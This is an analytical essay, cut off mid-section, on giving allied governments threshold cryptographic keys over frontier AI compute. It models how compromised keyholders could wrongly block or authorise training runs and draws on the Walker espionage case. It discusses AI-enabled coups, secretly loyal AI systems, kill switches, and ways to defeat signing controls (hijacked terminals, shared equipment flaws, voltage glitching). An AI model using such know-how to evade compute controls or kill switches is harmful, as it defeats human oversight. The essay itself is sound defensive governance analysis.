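# Weakest-link security when allied governments hold keys to frontier AI compute

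## How allied governments could hold keys to AI compute

Shared control of AI compute is a proposed arrangement in which several governments each hold a cryptographic key, and the chips that train the most advanced AI systems run only while enough of those governments agree. Nobody has built such a system. Compute is the processing power of specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A training run is the long calculation on those chips that produces an AI model. The host country is the one whose compute comes under shared control, and a keyholder is a government that holds a key. Most proposals make the United States the host because it controls most of the world's AI compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) puts the American share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at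 5%.

Suppose that nine allied governments hold keys, and a foreign intelligence service has recruited an official in the office that signs approvals for one of them. The service can use that official to withhold an approval that the government meant to give, or to issue one that it never decided on. Whether either act does damage depends on how many approvals the chips need and on what the other eight offices notice. Security engineers call this a weakest-link problem. Shared keys exist to stop one government from misusing compute, but they also make the system depend on the guards, clerks and computers of all nine.

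### Why anyone would want shared keys

The case for shared keys starts from a worry about coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can stall. A leader who replaced them with AI systems that obeyed no one else would no longer need anyone's consent.

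The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive might order an AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later generations until systems with that loyalty ran parts of the army. A small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could also use it to design weapons or plan a takeover that nobody else could match. Foreign governments have a stake in preventing this too. Davidson and colleagues argue that if one country is far enough ahead in AI, the people who seize power there might go on to control the rest of the world.

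Their recommendations include audits for secret loyalties, rules on what AI systems may help with and stronger government oversight. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while gaining power, though no one person could remove some of them, such as technically enforced terms of service. Giving keys to foreign governments extends that idea, because a president who can dismiss an inspector general has no power to dismiss the Dutch cabinet.

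Keyholders should let through only legitimate runs, which are those that meet rules the host country and the keyholders agreed on in advance. The rules might cap the amount of computation or forbid training a model to serve one person. A run that breaks the rules is illegitimate even if every keyholder has approved it, because someone may have stolen the approvals, forced them, or lied to get them.

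### How the lock would work

The lock uses public-key cryptography, which phones also use to check that an update came from the manufacturer. Each keyholder generates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and makes the other public. A device can use the secret key to compute a signature for a document, which is a number valid only for that document and that key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly compute the secret key from the public one.

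*Governable AI* (2025), a technical paper on hardware that enforces rules on AI systems, describes a signing procedure in which an official plugs a small device containing the secret key into a signing terminal. Software on the terminal reduces the document to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character, and passes the hash to the device, which signs it. The document and signature can then travel to the chips by any route, secure or not, because the hardware there recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check the signature against it, which reveals any tampering on the way. The terminal is a weak point because the official's device receives only the hash and signs whatever the terminal sends. A spy who controls the terminal can therefore get other documents signed whenever a colleague plugs in the device, without stealing the key.

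Keyholders could sign two kinds of document, operating licences and rulesets. An operating licence lets chips run at full speed until an expiry date, after which they stop or slow down unless the licence is renewed. The licence needs an expiry date because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it, and could block a message instructing it to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that withholding a renewal is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. A ruleset is a set of software rules that determine which workloads the chips may run. It might block any training run above a certain size unless the model has passed a safety test.

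*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a scheme in which licences and rulesets work together. Chip owners could otherwise ignore a stricter ruleset by never installing it, so each licence specifies a minimum ruleset version. A chip with an older ruleset stops working when it loads the new licence or when its old licence expires. Someone can deliver the licence by hand, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

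In the scheme described so far, one government could do all the signing. Sharing control means setting an approval threshold, usually written k of n, where at least k of the n keyholders must sign before an action goes ahead. Petrie and Aarne give the check in a few lines of code. The chip holds a list of authorised signers with their public keys. It computes the hash of the proposed update, then goes through the accompanying signatures. It skips any from a signer who is not on the list and any repeat signature from the same signer, so a stolen key counts only once. When it has k valid signatures from different signers, it accepts the update.

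Different changes can require different thresholds. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range. They also allow an update to change the list of signers, or k itself. This helps when a member joins or leaves, but it makes a single bad approval more dangerous, since an attacker who gathers enough signatures once might change these rules and no longer need the other signers' approval.

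Another way to divide control is to split one secret into shares. The best-known method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the secret as the value at zero of a random polynomial *f* of degree k − 1, where k is the number of shares needed to recover it. Keyholder *i* receives the value *f*(*i*). When k is 2, the polynomial is a straight line, so two points determine the secret, while a single point is compatible with every possible secret. If any six of nine keyholders should be able to recover the secret, the polynomial has degree five, and five shares together reveal nothing about it.

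A government that signs a licence for March with its own key can still refuse to sign one for April. With secret sharing, the participants combine their shares to rebuild the secret itself, and whoever runs the machine they use can keep a copy. In a hybrid method, the threshold signature, the holders of shares compute a joint signature without ever assembling the key. Separate signatures generally suit recurring decisions, while plain secret sharing suits something that should stay locked, such as an encrypted file.

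Separate signatures also leave a record of who approved what. It is harder for a government to show that it did not sign something, as Petrie and Aarne point out. It would probably need hardware evidence from every device that contains its key. A keyholder that suspects its key has been stolen might struggle to work out how many documents the thief has signed.

### What people have proposed

The line of proposals begins with *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which describes dividing control of the "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties. The parties would cast digital votes and vetoes over large uses of compute, and the chips would begin processing only when all of them had signed the workload. The paper cites as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that more than one authorised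 person must help to open. It names regulators, independent auditors and an international body as candidates for control rights, and allied governments were not yet central to the idea.

Sastry and colleagues called the proposal speculative and thought it might be justified only in extreme scenarios. One of the main difficulties they saw is that a veto makes it harder for a lone actor to do something reckless but gives enormous power to everyone who has one. They pointed to earlier cases in which well-meant vetoes blocked the progress they were supposed to protect. Another difficulty is that a keyholder cannot judge a run without knowing what is in it, and those details may be among the developer's most sensitive secrets. They suggested zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a claim is true without disclosing anything else, as one possible solution, but left this as a subject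 for research.

The fullest engineering design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, described by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues in a three-part report in April 2025. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out pass through the guarantee processor, so it can measure what the AI chip is doing and block it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys inside. The circuit could also blow microscopic fuses, so that the chip never works again. The designers want the whole design to be open source, because governments that distrust one another would have to inspect it. Any scheme of this kind depends heavily on the enclosure, because the host country has the chips on its own soil, and if its engineers can get past the casing, they can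 use the chips without the allies' keys.

The reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) describe several options for who must sign. In Aarne and Petrie (2025), *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the chips accept a new ruleset only if all participating states, or some large fraction of them, have signed it, so no state can rewrite the rules alone. A state can still leave by manufacturing chips without the mechanism, but that takes time and would give the others a chance to react. Operating licences could follow a different rule. Petrie and colleagues consider requiring signatures from all or a majority of a set of governments, or from any one of them. Aarne and Petrie favour the one-signature version as a guard against abuse, because every government in the set would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped working. This version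 looks weak as a way to stop a coup, since the host country would need a signature from only one ally, or could sign for itself if it holds a key.

Petrie and colleagues also mention a tighter option, in which chips need several states' approval for each large new training run. One reason to want this is that a ruleset can distinguish permitted from forbidden work only where the computations differ measurably. Guarantee processors could add up the arithmetic in a run across a whole data centre, but they cannot directly detect whom the finished model will serve. An automatic rule would therefore miss a secret loyalty, so the judgement falls to the people who review a run and decide whether to sign, which makes the signing office worth infiltrating.

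*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that could reinforce one another: domestic regulation of the largest training runs, an international agency to monitor that regulation, an agreement to keep advanced chips from states that stay outside, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out frontier training runs. Belfield argues that such a partnership could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project controlled by one state or technology company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises Belfield's version of multiparty control as requiring cryptographic approval from all the parties before a large run begins. Unanimity gives every ally a real check on the host, but it also lets one reluctant or captured ally stop the run.

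The philosopher William MacAskill has since proposed which countries would hold the keys. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (26 January 2026), he sketches a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He models it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network. The project would have nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because the semiconductor supply chain depends on them.

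The formal voting rules would give the host country, the United States, a lot of power. It gets 52% of the votes, and a simple majority decides most questions. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Members need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, but MacAskill's list of major decisions doesn't include approving a training run. Under the current draft, the United States could apparently approve one by itself.

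MacAskill relies on hardware and cryptography to restrain the host, in case the United States takes full control of the data centres once the project has succeeded. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and all of them would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could access. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and distribute parts to the founding members, so that two-thirds of them (six of the nine) must agree before anyone can unlock the model. This is secret sharing in the sense above, and in a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill names Shamir's method as one way to do it. MacAskill would lock the finished model, whereas Sastry and colleagues would lock the start of the run.

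MacAskill would give all nine leaderships access to the kill switches, but does not say whether any one of them could shut everything down or several would have to act together. Requiring all nine to agree seems to be ruled out, since a switch that guards against the United States can hardly need American consent, but any number from one to eight fits the text. This is a serious gap for security, because if one member is enough, a spy or blackmailer in the least careful of the nine capitals could turn off the whole project.

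MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. The newsletter edition describes a milder variant, which he credits to Finnveden, in which each founding member owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own fraction at any time. This would limit the damage one captured government could do, but it would also be a weaker restraint on a host that owns half the chips. MacAskill calls the note work in progress from a line of research that he does not currently intend to continue. He expects many of the specifics to be wrong and says he has become more hesitant about the whole idea since he first wrote it.

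### How close any of this is to working

In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and sorted them on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. Ansari rated multiparty cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, a category reserved for concepts without a clear path to implementation. No prototype existed. Open questions included how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, and what should happen when one of them does not respond, all of which are important because the system's security depends on its keyholders.

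*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a more recent survey, catalogues the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the eight include kill switches, four include approval from some authority before training, and three include licences that chips check through their firmware, the low-level software built into them. The catalogue has no category for a lock that several governments must open together.

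The components of a multiparty control system are closer to ready than the complete system. Manufacturers have long used signatures to control firmware updates, and requiring k signatures instead of one is a small change to the code. Ansari rates chip-level off-switches one step closer to ready than multiparty control, at "requires R&D", and describes a design with thousands of tiny security blocks scattered across a chip, each of which stops working if its licence runs out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Transistor count is therefore evidently not the obstacle. Ansari's objection to remote shutdown is mainly political, because many states would refuse to let anyone else hold that much leverage over them. People have suggested spreading the authority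 across several countries, but nobody has worked out the details.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if a manufacturer started in earnest at the end of 2026, the lock would cover frontier training sometime between 2030 and 2034. A firmware update to existing chips could arrive much sooner, but it would need the manufacturers' help, and an attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at a precise moment.

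### Two ways for the lock to fail

An attacker can gain influence over a keyholder by compromise or by coercion. Compromise means gaining control of a key, or of the people or machines that use it, without the government's consent, for example by recruiting an official. Coercion means threatening a government with harm to make it sign or refuse to sign. Either can produce a signature the government would otherwise have withheld, or block one it would otherwise have given.

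In a wrongful block, an attacker who controls or pressures keyholders stops or delays a legitimate training run. The attacker might be a rival state that wants to slow the host country's AI programme, and it may only need to keep a signature from arriving. In a wrongful authorisation, an illegitimate run goes ahead with signatures that someone has stolen, forced or obtained by deception. The most likely attacker in this case is the one the lock was meant to restrain, a leader in the host country who needs a few more approvals to train an AI that obeys only them. Raising the approval threshold, k, makes wrongful authorisation harder but wrongful block easier.

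## How many keyholders an attacker needs

The chips accept a run only if at least k of the n keyholders sign it. If no honest keyholder will sign an illegitimate run, an attacker needs k keys to authorise one. Blocking a legitimate run takes n − k + 1 keys, because withholding only n − k would leave k keyholders who could still sign. With nine keyholders and a threshold of six, a wrongful authorisation takes six keys and a wrongful block takes four.

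Blocking a rule takes n − k + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie give n − k as the number a major state would need to stop the others from imposing rules on it, which is one too few. With nine votes and a threshold of six, three refusals still leave the six signatures needed to pass the rule, so the state would need four.

The two counts always add up to n + 1, so raising the threshold k by one adds a key to one count and removes a key from the other. Adding keyholders can raise both counts (with thirteen keyholders and a threshold of seven, either attack needs seven keys), but each new keyholder is also a new target. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), the source of the secret-sharing method described above, sets out the same trade-off for a company that signs its cheques electronically. If any three executives can sign together, a dishonest one needs two accomplices. If all of them must sign,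 forgery is very hard, but giving every member a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". Shamir's compromise for protecting a key is n = 2k − 1. For nine keyholders, that means a threshold of five, and either attack needs five keys.

Hardware designers also have to choose how many keyholders to require. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) describes a device that splits a secret key among several chips in case a manufacturer has sabotaged one of them. If all *t* chips must take part, the key stays safe even when *t* − 1 of them collude. With a lower threshold *k*, the device keeps working unless more than *t* − *k* chips fail. The prototype's designers required all the chips, accepting less robustness for the most secrecy.

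### Weakest links and best shots

Counting keys treats every keyholder as equally hard to attack. To allow for differences, let pᵢ be the chance that an attacker has compromised keyholder *i* when a decision is due. Assume for now that these risks are independent, so that success against one government makes success against another no more likely. Under unanimity, where all n keyholders must sign, a legitimate run is safe from a block only if the attacker has failed everywhere. Writing ∏ for the product over all keyholders:

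chance of a wrongful block = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

For a wrongful authorisation the attacker must have succeeded everywhere:

chance of a wrongful authorisation = ∏pᵢ

The first result is always at least as large as the largest pᵢ, so one careless government keeps the risk of a block high, however careful the others are. The second is never larger than the smallest pᵢ, so one very careful government keeps the risk of a wrongful authorisation low. "Weakest link" therefore describes blocking under unanimity well, but not wrongful authorisation.

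Economists have names for both situations, which Jack Hirshleifer distinguished in 1983 in work on public goods (benefits that everyone in a group shares whether or not they helped provide them). In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied Hirshleifer's cases to the reliability of computer systems and illustrated them with a city's defences. If the city has one wall of uneven height, its safety depends on the lowest point, which is the weakest-link case. If it has several walls, its safety depends on the highest, which is the best-shot case. Under unanimity, protection against a wrongful block is a weakest-link good because it depends on the least secure keyholder, while protection against a wrongful authorisation is a best-shot good because it depends on the most secure one.

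Thresholds below unanimity fall between the weakest-link and best-shot cases. Suppose an attacker can defeat any security service up to a certain standard and none above it. If six of nine keyholders must approve a run, the attacker can block one once it can defeat the fourth-weakest keyholder, and can authorise one once it can defeat the sixth-weakest. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) similarly treats Hirshleifer's two cases as the extremes of a range that includes "weaker link" and "better shot".

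The difference also affects how hard each government is likely to try. In Varian's model, each participant chooses how much effort to make, bears the cost of that effort, and benefits if the system works. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful participant, so reliability depends on whoever has the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a very low ratio, which is why Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow. In the best-shot case, the participant with the highest ratio makes all the effort and the others free ride.

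For keyholders, this suggests two different problems. Protection against blocking might be only as strong as the security of an ally that gains little from the host's AI programme and would have to rebuild its security service to guard a key properly. With wrongful authorisation, every ally has an excuse to spend less on security, because the country with the best counter-intelligence service can stop a forged approval by itself. If enough allies reason that way, every pᵢ in the product ∏pᵢ rises.

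Some experimental evidence supports the model's account of incentives. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had participants contribute in sequence and found, as theory predicts, that free riding is lowest under a weakest-link rule and highest under a best-shot rule. Cabinets may behave differently from experimental subjects. Varian's remedy for the weakest-link case is a negligence rule, which sets a standard of care and makes anyone who falls below it pay for the losses a failure causes others.

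### A worked example

Nobody has measured the chance that a foreign intelligence service could take over a government's signing office, so the probabilities below are illustrative. Suppose that eight of nine keyholders each have a 2% chance of compromise and the ninth, a careless ally, has a 20% chance. For simplicity, the same figures apply to both kinds of attack. In practice, blocking should be easier, because an attacker can do it without being able to use any key.

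Under unanimity, the chance that the attacker fails against all nine governments is 0.98⁸ × 0.80, or about 68%, which leaves a 32% chance of a wrongful block. Without the careless ally, the chance of a wrongful block would be 15%, so that one government accounts for about half the risk. The chance of a wrongful authorisation is 0.02⁸ × 0.20, or about five in a million billion.

For other thresholds, we calculate the chance that the attacker holds at least *m* of the nine keys. The attacker may hold *m* or more of the eight well-guarded keys, or exactly *m* − 1 of them and the careless ally's key. The chance of holding exactly *j* of the eight comes from the binomial formula, C(8, *j*) × 0.02ʲ × 0.98⁸⁻ʲ, where C(8, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* governments from eight.

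With a threshold of six, an attacker needs four keys to wrongfully block an action. The chance of compromising four or more well-guarded keys is about 0.001%. The chance of compromising exactly three is about 0.04%, and in a fifth of those cases (0.008%) the careless ally's key is compromised too. The total chance of a wrongful block is therefore about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. A wrongful authorisation requires six keys, and its chance is about 0.000004%, or one in 28 million. The other rows are calculated the same way.

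| Signatures required, of nine | Keys for a wrongful authorisation | Chance | Keys for a wrongful block | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32% | 9 | under 0.000001% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.8% | 8 | under 0.000001% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.24% | 7 | under 0.000001% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0002% | 5 | 0.0002% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.000004% | 4 | 0.009% |
| 7 | 7 | under 0.000001% | 3 | 0.24% |
| 8 | 8 | under 0.000001% | 2 | 3.8% |
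| 9 | 9 | under 0.000001% | 1 | 32% |

The careless ally still matters when six of nine signatures are required, though much less in absolute terms. If it were as careful as the rest, the chance of a block would fall from 0.009% to 0.002%. Raising the threshold from six signatures to seven has a larger effect, making a block 26 times as likely.

These figures are for an outsider who starts with no signatures. The leader in the coup scenario already has the host's signature and needs only five more from the other eight keyholders. If the host is one of the well-guarded governments, seven of its allies are at 2% and one is at 20%, and the leader's chance of getting all five is about 0.0001%, or one in 900,000. That is about thirty times the outsider's chance but still very small. However, a host that shares intelligence and equipment with its allies probably knows their weaknesses better than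 most attackers do, so 2% may be too low.

The bigger objection concerns independence. Add a 1% chance of a common-cause compromise, such as a flaw in signing equipment that all nine governments bought from the same supplier, and suppose that it exposes every key at once. The overall chance of a wrongful authorisation at six of nine is then:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000000035 ≈ 1%

Practically all of the risk comes from the common cause, a flaw that exposes all nine keys at once. This is about 280,000 times as likely as an attacker stealing six keys one by one, 9,000 times as likely as a host stealing five keys to add to its own, and 110 times as likely as an attacker blocking authorisation by compromising four keyholders separately. Raising the threshold above six doesn't protect against wrongful authorisation through such a flaw. Even if all nine keyholders must approve, the flaw raises the chance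 of wrongful authorisation from five in a million billion to 1%.

The 1% is invented, like the other inputs, but the conclusion holds for much smaller values. With a six-of-nine threshold, separate thefts would be an outsider's likelier route to a wrongful authorisation only if the common-cause risk were below one in 28 million. This risk is why the design in *A Touch of Evil* assumes that independent companies have designed and made the chips. It also helps explain why Petrie and Aarne want signatures that can withstand quantum computers, since a machine that could break the signature algorithm could work out all the secret keys from the public ones. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that a threshold does not by itself make a system more secure than one with a single key.

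### Whether the host must always sign

Giving keys to allies could make a wrongful authorisation more likely than if the host held the only key. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report from NIST, the American standards institute, points out that splitting a key gives attackers more places to attack, and that a low threshold can then make an attack easier than it would be against a single key. In the table's example, an outsider has a 2% chance of getting a run approved if the host holds the only key, but a 3.8% chance if there are nine keys and any two are sufficient.

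Making the host's signature mandatory removes this danger. The chips would then check for the host's signature and, separately, for signatures from enough allies. Every wrongful authorisation would have to include a host signature, so

chance(host signature and enough allied signatures) ≤ chance(host signature).

The inequality holds however careless the allies are, and whether or not the compromises of different keys are independent. It does assume that adding allies leaves the host's own key as safe as before, which might be false if everyone moves to the same new signing equipment. The check is not difficult to implement. NIST describes a signature scheme that can require one signature from each of three groups with different roles, and here the host would be a group with one member. Changes to the list of signers would also have to require the host's signature, or an attacker with enough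 allied keys could remove the requirement for it.

The drawback is that an attacker gains another way to block a training run. In the example, requiring the host and any five of the eight allies raises the chance of a wrongful block from 0.009% to about 2%, because an attacker who has compromised the host's signing office doesn't need to compromise any other keyholder. The political drawback is probably smaller, since a host government that objects to a training run on its own soil already has many other ways to stop it.

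Requiring the host's signature gives no protection against the host's own leader, who will sign, so protection then depends entirely on the allied signatures the rule requires. Any allied requirement is still an improvement over a host that holds the only key, because a leader who controls that key can approve a run with certainty. Adding allied keys can therefore only reduce the risk of wrongful authorisation, whether by the host's leader or by someone else, provided that the host's signature stays mandatory and its key does not become easier to steal.

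Giving the host extra votes makes its key more useful to a thief. Shamir describes a company in which the president holds three shares of a key, each vice-president two and each executive one, with any three shares enough to sign. The president can then sign alone, and so can anyone who steals the president's shares. If the host's signature is mandatory instead, an attacker needs the host's key but cannot sign with that key alone.

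The project that MacAskill sketched for Forethought mixes these arrangements. The United States holds a majority of the votes, so every formal decision needs its consent, but the proposal does not require it to be one of the six members who unlock the encrypted model. A thief with six allied shares could therefore unlock a model that the allied governments had no authority to release even if they all voted together.

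### When one weak ally decides the outcome

So far we have assumed that every honest keyholder signs legitimate runs and refuses illegitimate ones. Real governments will disagree, make mistakes and believe false things, and when they do, a single captured key becomes far more useful to an attacker.

Suppose the threshold is six of nine and the host wants to train a model that breaks the agreed rules. It has persuaded four allies to sign, perhaps by misdescribing the run. With its own signature it has five, and it needs one more from any of the remaining four governments. If the careless ally is among those four, the chance that an attacker has compromised at least one of them is 1 − 0.98³ × 0.80, or about 25%. If that ally were as careful as the others, the chance would be about 8%.

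Honest disagreement also makes it easier for an attacker to block a legitimate run. If three of the nine governments honestly oppose the run, the other six must all sign to reach the six-signature threshold. The system then has weakest-link security, because one captured key among those six is enough to stop the run. The chance of that is 28% with the careless ally among the six, compared with 11% if that ally were as careful as the rest.

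One keyholder's signature decides the outcome only when exactly k − 1 of the others sign. If a keyholder's chance of compromise rises, the chance of a wrongful authorisation therefore rises by that increase multiplied by the chance that exactly k − 1 of the others sign. When the only improper signatures come from separate compromises, the chance that exactly five of the other eight sign is about 0.00002%, so the 18 percentage points that separate the careless ally from the rest hardly matter. When five governments have already signed in good faith, that difference raises the chance of a wrongful authorisation by almost the full 18 points.

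An attacker with one captured key can therefore keep it unused and wait for a close vote, so the chance of compromise is not really a fixed property of each government. In a version of Varian's model that includes an attacker, the attacker gives up if the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than its own, and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the defender's ratio is higher, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps trying anyway. A key that can stop every training run is worth much more to an attacker than one that matters only in close votes, so moving from six of nine to unanimity would probably raise every government's risk of compromise as well as the number of keys that can cause a block. The 32% in the example does not include this increase in individual risk.

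### What one key can do to each kind of decision

Two of the actions that keyholders might take need some explanation.

The first is extending a ruleset. In the basic configuration that Aarne and Petrie propose, all the approving states must sign any change to the rules, and each ruleset expires after a set time, for example three months. If the states couldn't agree on a new one, every chip would lock down, and a state that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could gain by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller group, possibly a single state, extend the current ruleset.

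If one state's signature is enough to extend the rules, a state could agree to stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder, but then a large enough group can refuse to extend the rules and use that as leverage. If there are only three approving states or blocs, two are enough to do this.

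Kill switches reverse the counts, because members sign to stop the compute rather than to keep it running. If any *m* of nine members can trigger a shutdown, an attacker needs *m* keys to cause one and 9 − *m* + 1 to prevent one. A kill switch that any single member can trigger is therefore as easy to abuse as a licence that all nine must renew. But if a government stops responding, the licence lapses, whereas compute with a kill switch keeps running.

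The table assumes nine keyholders, and where it says "nothing alone" it assumes that the other votes are not one short of the threshold.

| Action | Signatures required | What one captured key can do |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | All nine, as in Belfield | Block any run, but authorise none |
| Change the ruleset | All nine, as in the basic configuration of Aarne and Petrie | Stop any change, including an urgent tightening of the rules |
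| Change the ruleset | Six of nine | Nothing alone |
| Renew an operating licence | Any one, the version Aarne and Petrie favour | Keep chips running that the other eight want stopped |
| Renew an operating licence | Five of nine | Nothing alone |
| Renew an operating licence | All nine | Stop the chips by withholding the renewal |
| Extend the current ruleset | Any one | Keep old rules in force on some chips after the others have agreed to stricter ones |
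| Extend the current ruleset | Five of nine | Nothing alone |
| Unlock the finished model | Six of nine, as in Forethought | Nothing alone |
| Use a kill switch | Any one, a possible reading of Forethought | Shut down every data centre in the project |
| Use a kill switch | Five of nine | Nothing alone |

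## Spies inside allied governments: what the record shows

The worked example used illustrative figures of a 2% chance of compromise for careful keyholders and 20% for a careless one. Past espionage cases are the natural source of better figures. A signing key needs few custodians, perhaps a dozen officials and technicians in each country, so the facts that matter about a past spy are what that person could access and how long they spied before being stopped.

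Duration matters because pᵢ is the chance that an attacker already controls keyholder *i* when a decision is due. Suppose that each year there is a chance *r* that a spy gets into the signing office, and that a spy stays for *D* years on average. If spies are rare enough that two seldom overlap,

pᵢ ≈ r × D

If an office has a spy in it for one year out of every fifty, its pᵢ is 2%. If the spy stays for ten of the fifty years, pᵢ is 20%. Two governments can therefore vet their staff equally well and still differ tenfold in risk if one takes ten times as long to find a spy.

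### The sailor who sold cipher keys

The closest match to a stolen compute key comes from the United States, the likely host. In October 1967 John Walker was a watch officer at the Navy's Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and short of money because the bar he owned was struggling. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), he photocopied a secret key list, drove to Washington the next day and walked into the Soviet embassy. The list gave the following month's settings for a cipher machine called the KL-47. The KGB's Washington station chief compared its markings with papers from another spy, decided it was genuine and paid Walker a few thousand dollars.

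In early January 1968 Walker delivered a key list for the KW-7, American forces' most widely used cipher machine. Later that month North Korea captured a US spy ship, the *Pueblo*, with a KW-7 on board. The services knew they had lost the machine, but according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, they had always assumed that the Soviets could not read their messages without the key lists. Open-source designs for shared control of compute rest on the same assumption, because only the keys would be secret.

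Walker once remarked that "KMart has better security than the Navy," according to his obituary in The Independent. He held a top secret cryptographic clearance, had excellent efficiency reports, and had passed a psychological evaluation for people who work with nuclear weapons. In Norfolk he used his status as an armed forces courier to carry papers to his quarters, where he photographed them. At a later post in San Diego he had to get them past several checkpoints with Marine guards. When his clearance came up for renewal, he forged the paperwork.

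The KGB handled Walker in a way that left investigators little to find. It planned only two deliveries a year, using hiding places around Washington. After the first month, no Soviet officer met him in person for a decade, and only a few people in Moscow knew about him.

Major Laura Heath later studied one of the systems Walker betrayed, the broadcasts that carried orders to ships at sea. She concludes in her thesis abstract, reprinted in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009), that the Navy had effectively no way to detect or prevent an insider's theft. Far too many people had access to the keys. Background checks were cursory and often late. Audits could not have detected illicit copying even in theory, because a photographed key list is still in the safe when the auditor counts it. Several organisations shared responsibility for security, leaving gaps. Nine governments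 sharing one lock would have to work hard to avoid such gaps.

The Navy did see signs of a leak. In *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997), a US Navy captain describes Soviet ships that kept turning up in exactly the right places to watch exercises and weapons tests. Rich Haver, a senior intelligence analyst, noticed from the early 1970s that the Soviets knew things they should not have known, but he had no proof. Smith compares this with the German navy's faith in its Enigma cipher machine during the Second World War. In both cases there were other possible explanations, such as careless talk, and replacing the ciphers would have been enormously expensive. The National Security Agency, which was responsible for the American systems, may also have been reluctant to believe that they had failed. Even new ciphers would not have helped for long, because Walker and his accomplice could have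 passed on the new keys too.

The accomplice was Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman whom Walker recruited before retiring in 1976. Whitworth kept the supply going until he left the service in 1983, so the theft continued after Walker lost his own access. Walker also recruited his older brother, who worked for a defence contractor, and his son, a sailor on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*. He tried and failed to recruit a daughter in the Army.

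A family quarrel ended the spying. Walker's former wife, Barbara, who had known about it since the late 1960s, reported him to the FBI in November 1984. The agent who interviewed her saw her drinking, suspected a grudge and recommended no follow-up, so the Boston office filed the report away. A month later, a supervisor found the report during a routine check of inactive files and sent it to Norfolk. The FBI arrested Walker on 20 May 1985, seventeen years and seven months after his visit to the embassy.

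A KGB defector told the FBI that Walker's material had let the Soviets decipher more than a million messages. Smith thinks many were months old when the Soviets read them and of doubtful tactical use. He thinks the worst damage came from what the Soviet navy learned about its own weaknesses and the next American weapons. Walker claimed he had sold mostly old key lists, which the Navy guarded less closely, but few commentators believe him.

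A signing key differs from a cipher key in ways that help the defender. Chips can reject signatures made with a revoked key, but an old cipher key still opens any message that an enemy recorded while it was in use. A signing device can also be built never to release its key, so a spy has no key sheet to photograph. A forged approval has to reach the chips, where somebody may notice it, while an enemy can decipher a message without the sender finding out. But a custodian who can use the device doesn't need to copy the key, and changing keys often does little against someone who is present for every change.

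### Spies in the posts that matter

A signing office would employ far fewer people than the thousands who handled naval key lists, but that is little reassurance, because spies do not turn up in government jobs at random. Several of the best-known spies held posts that only a few people ever hold, and some of them were in charge of security.

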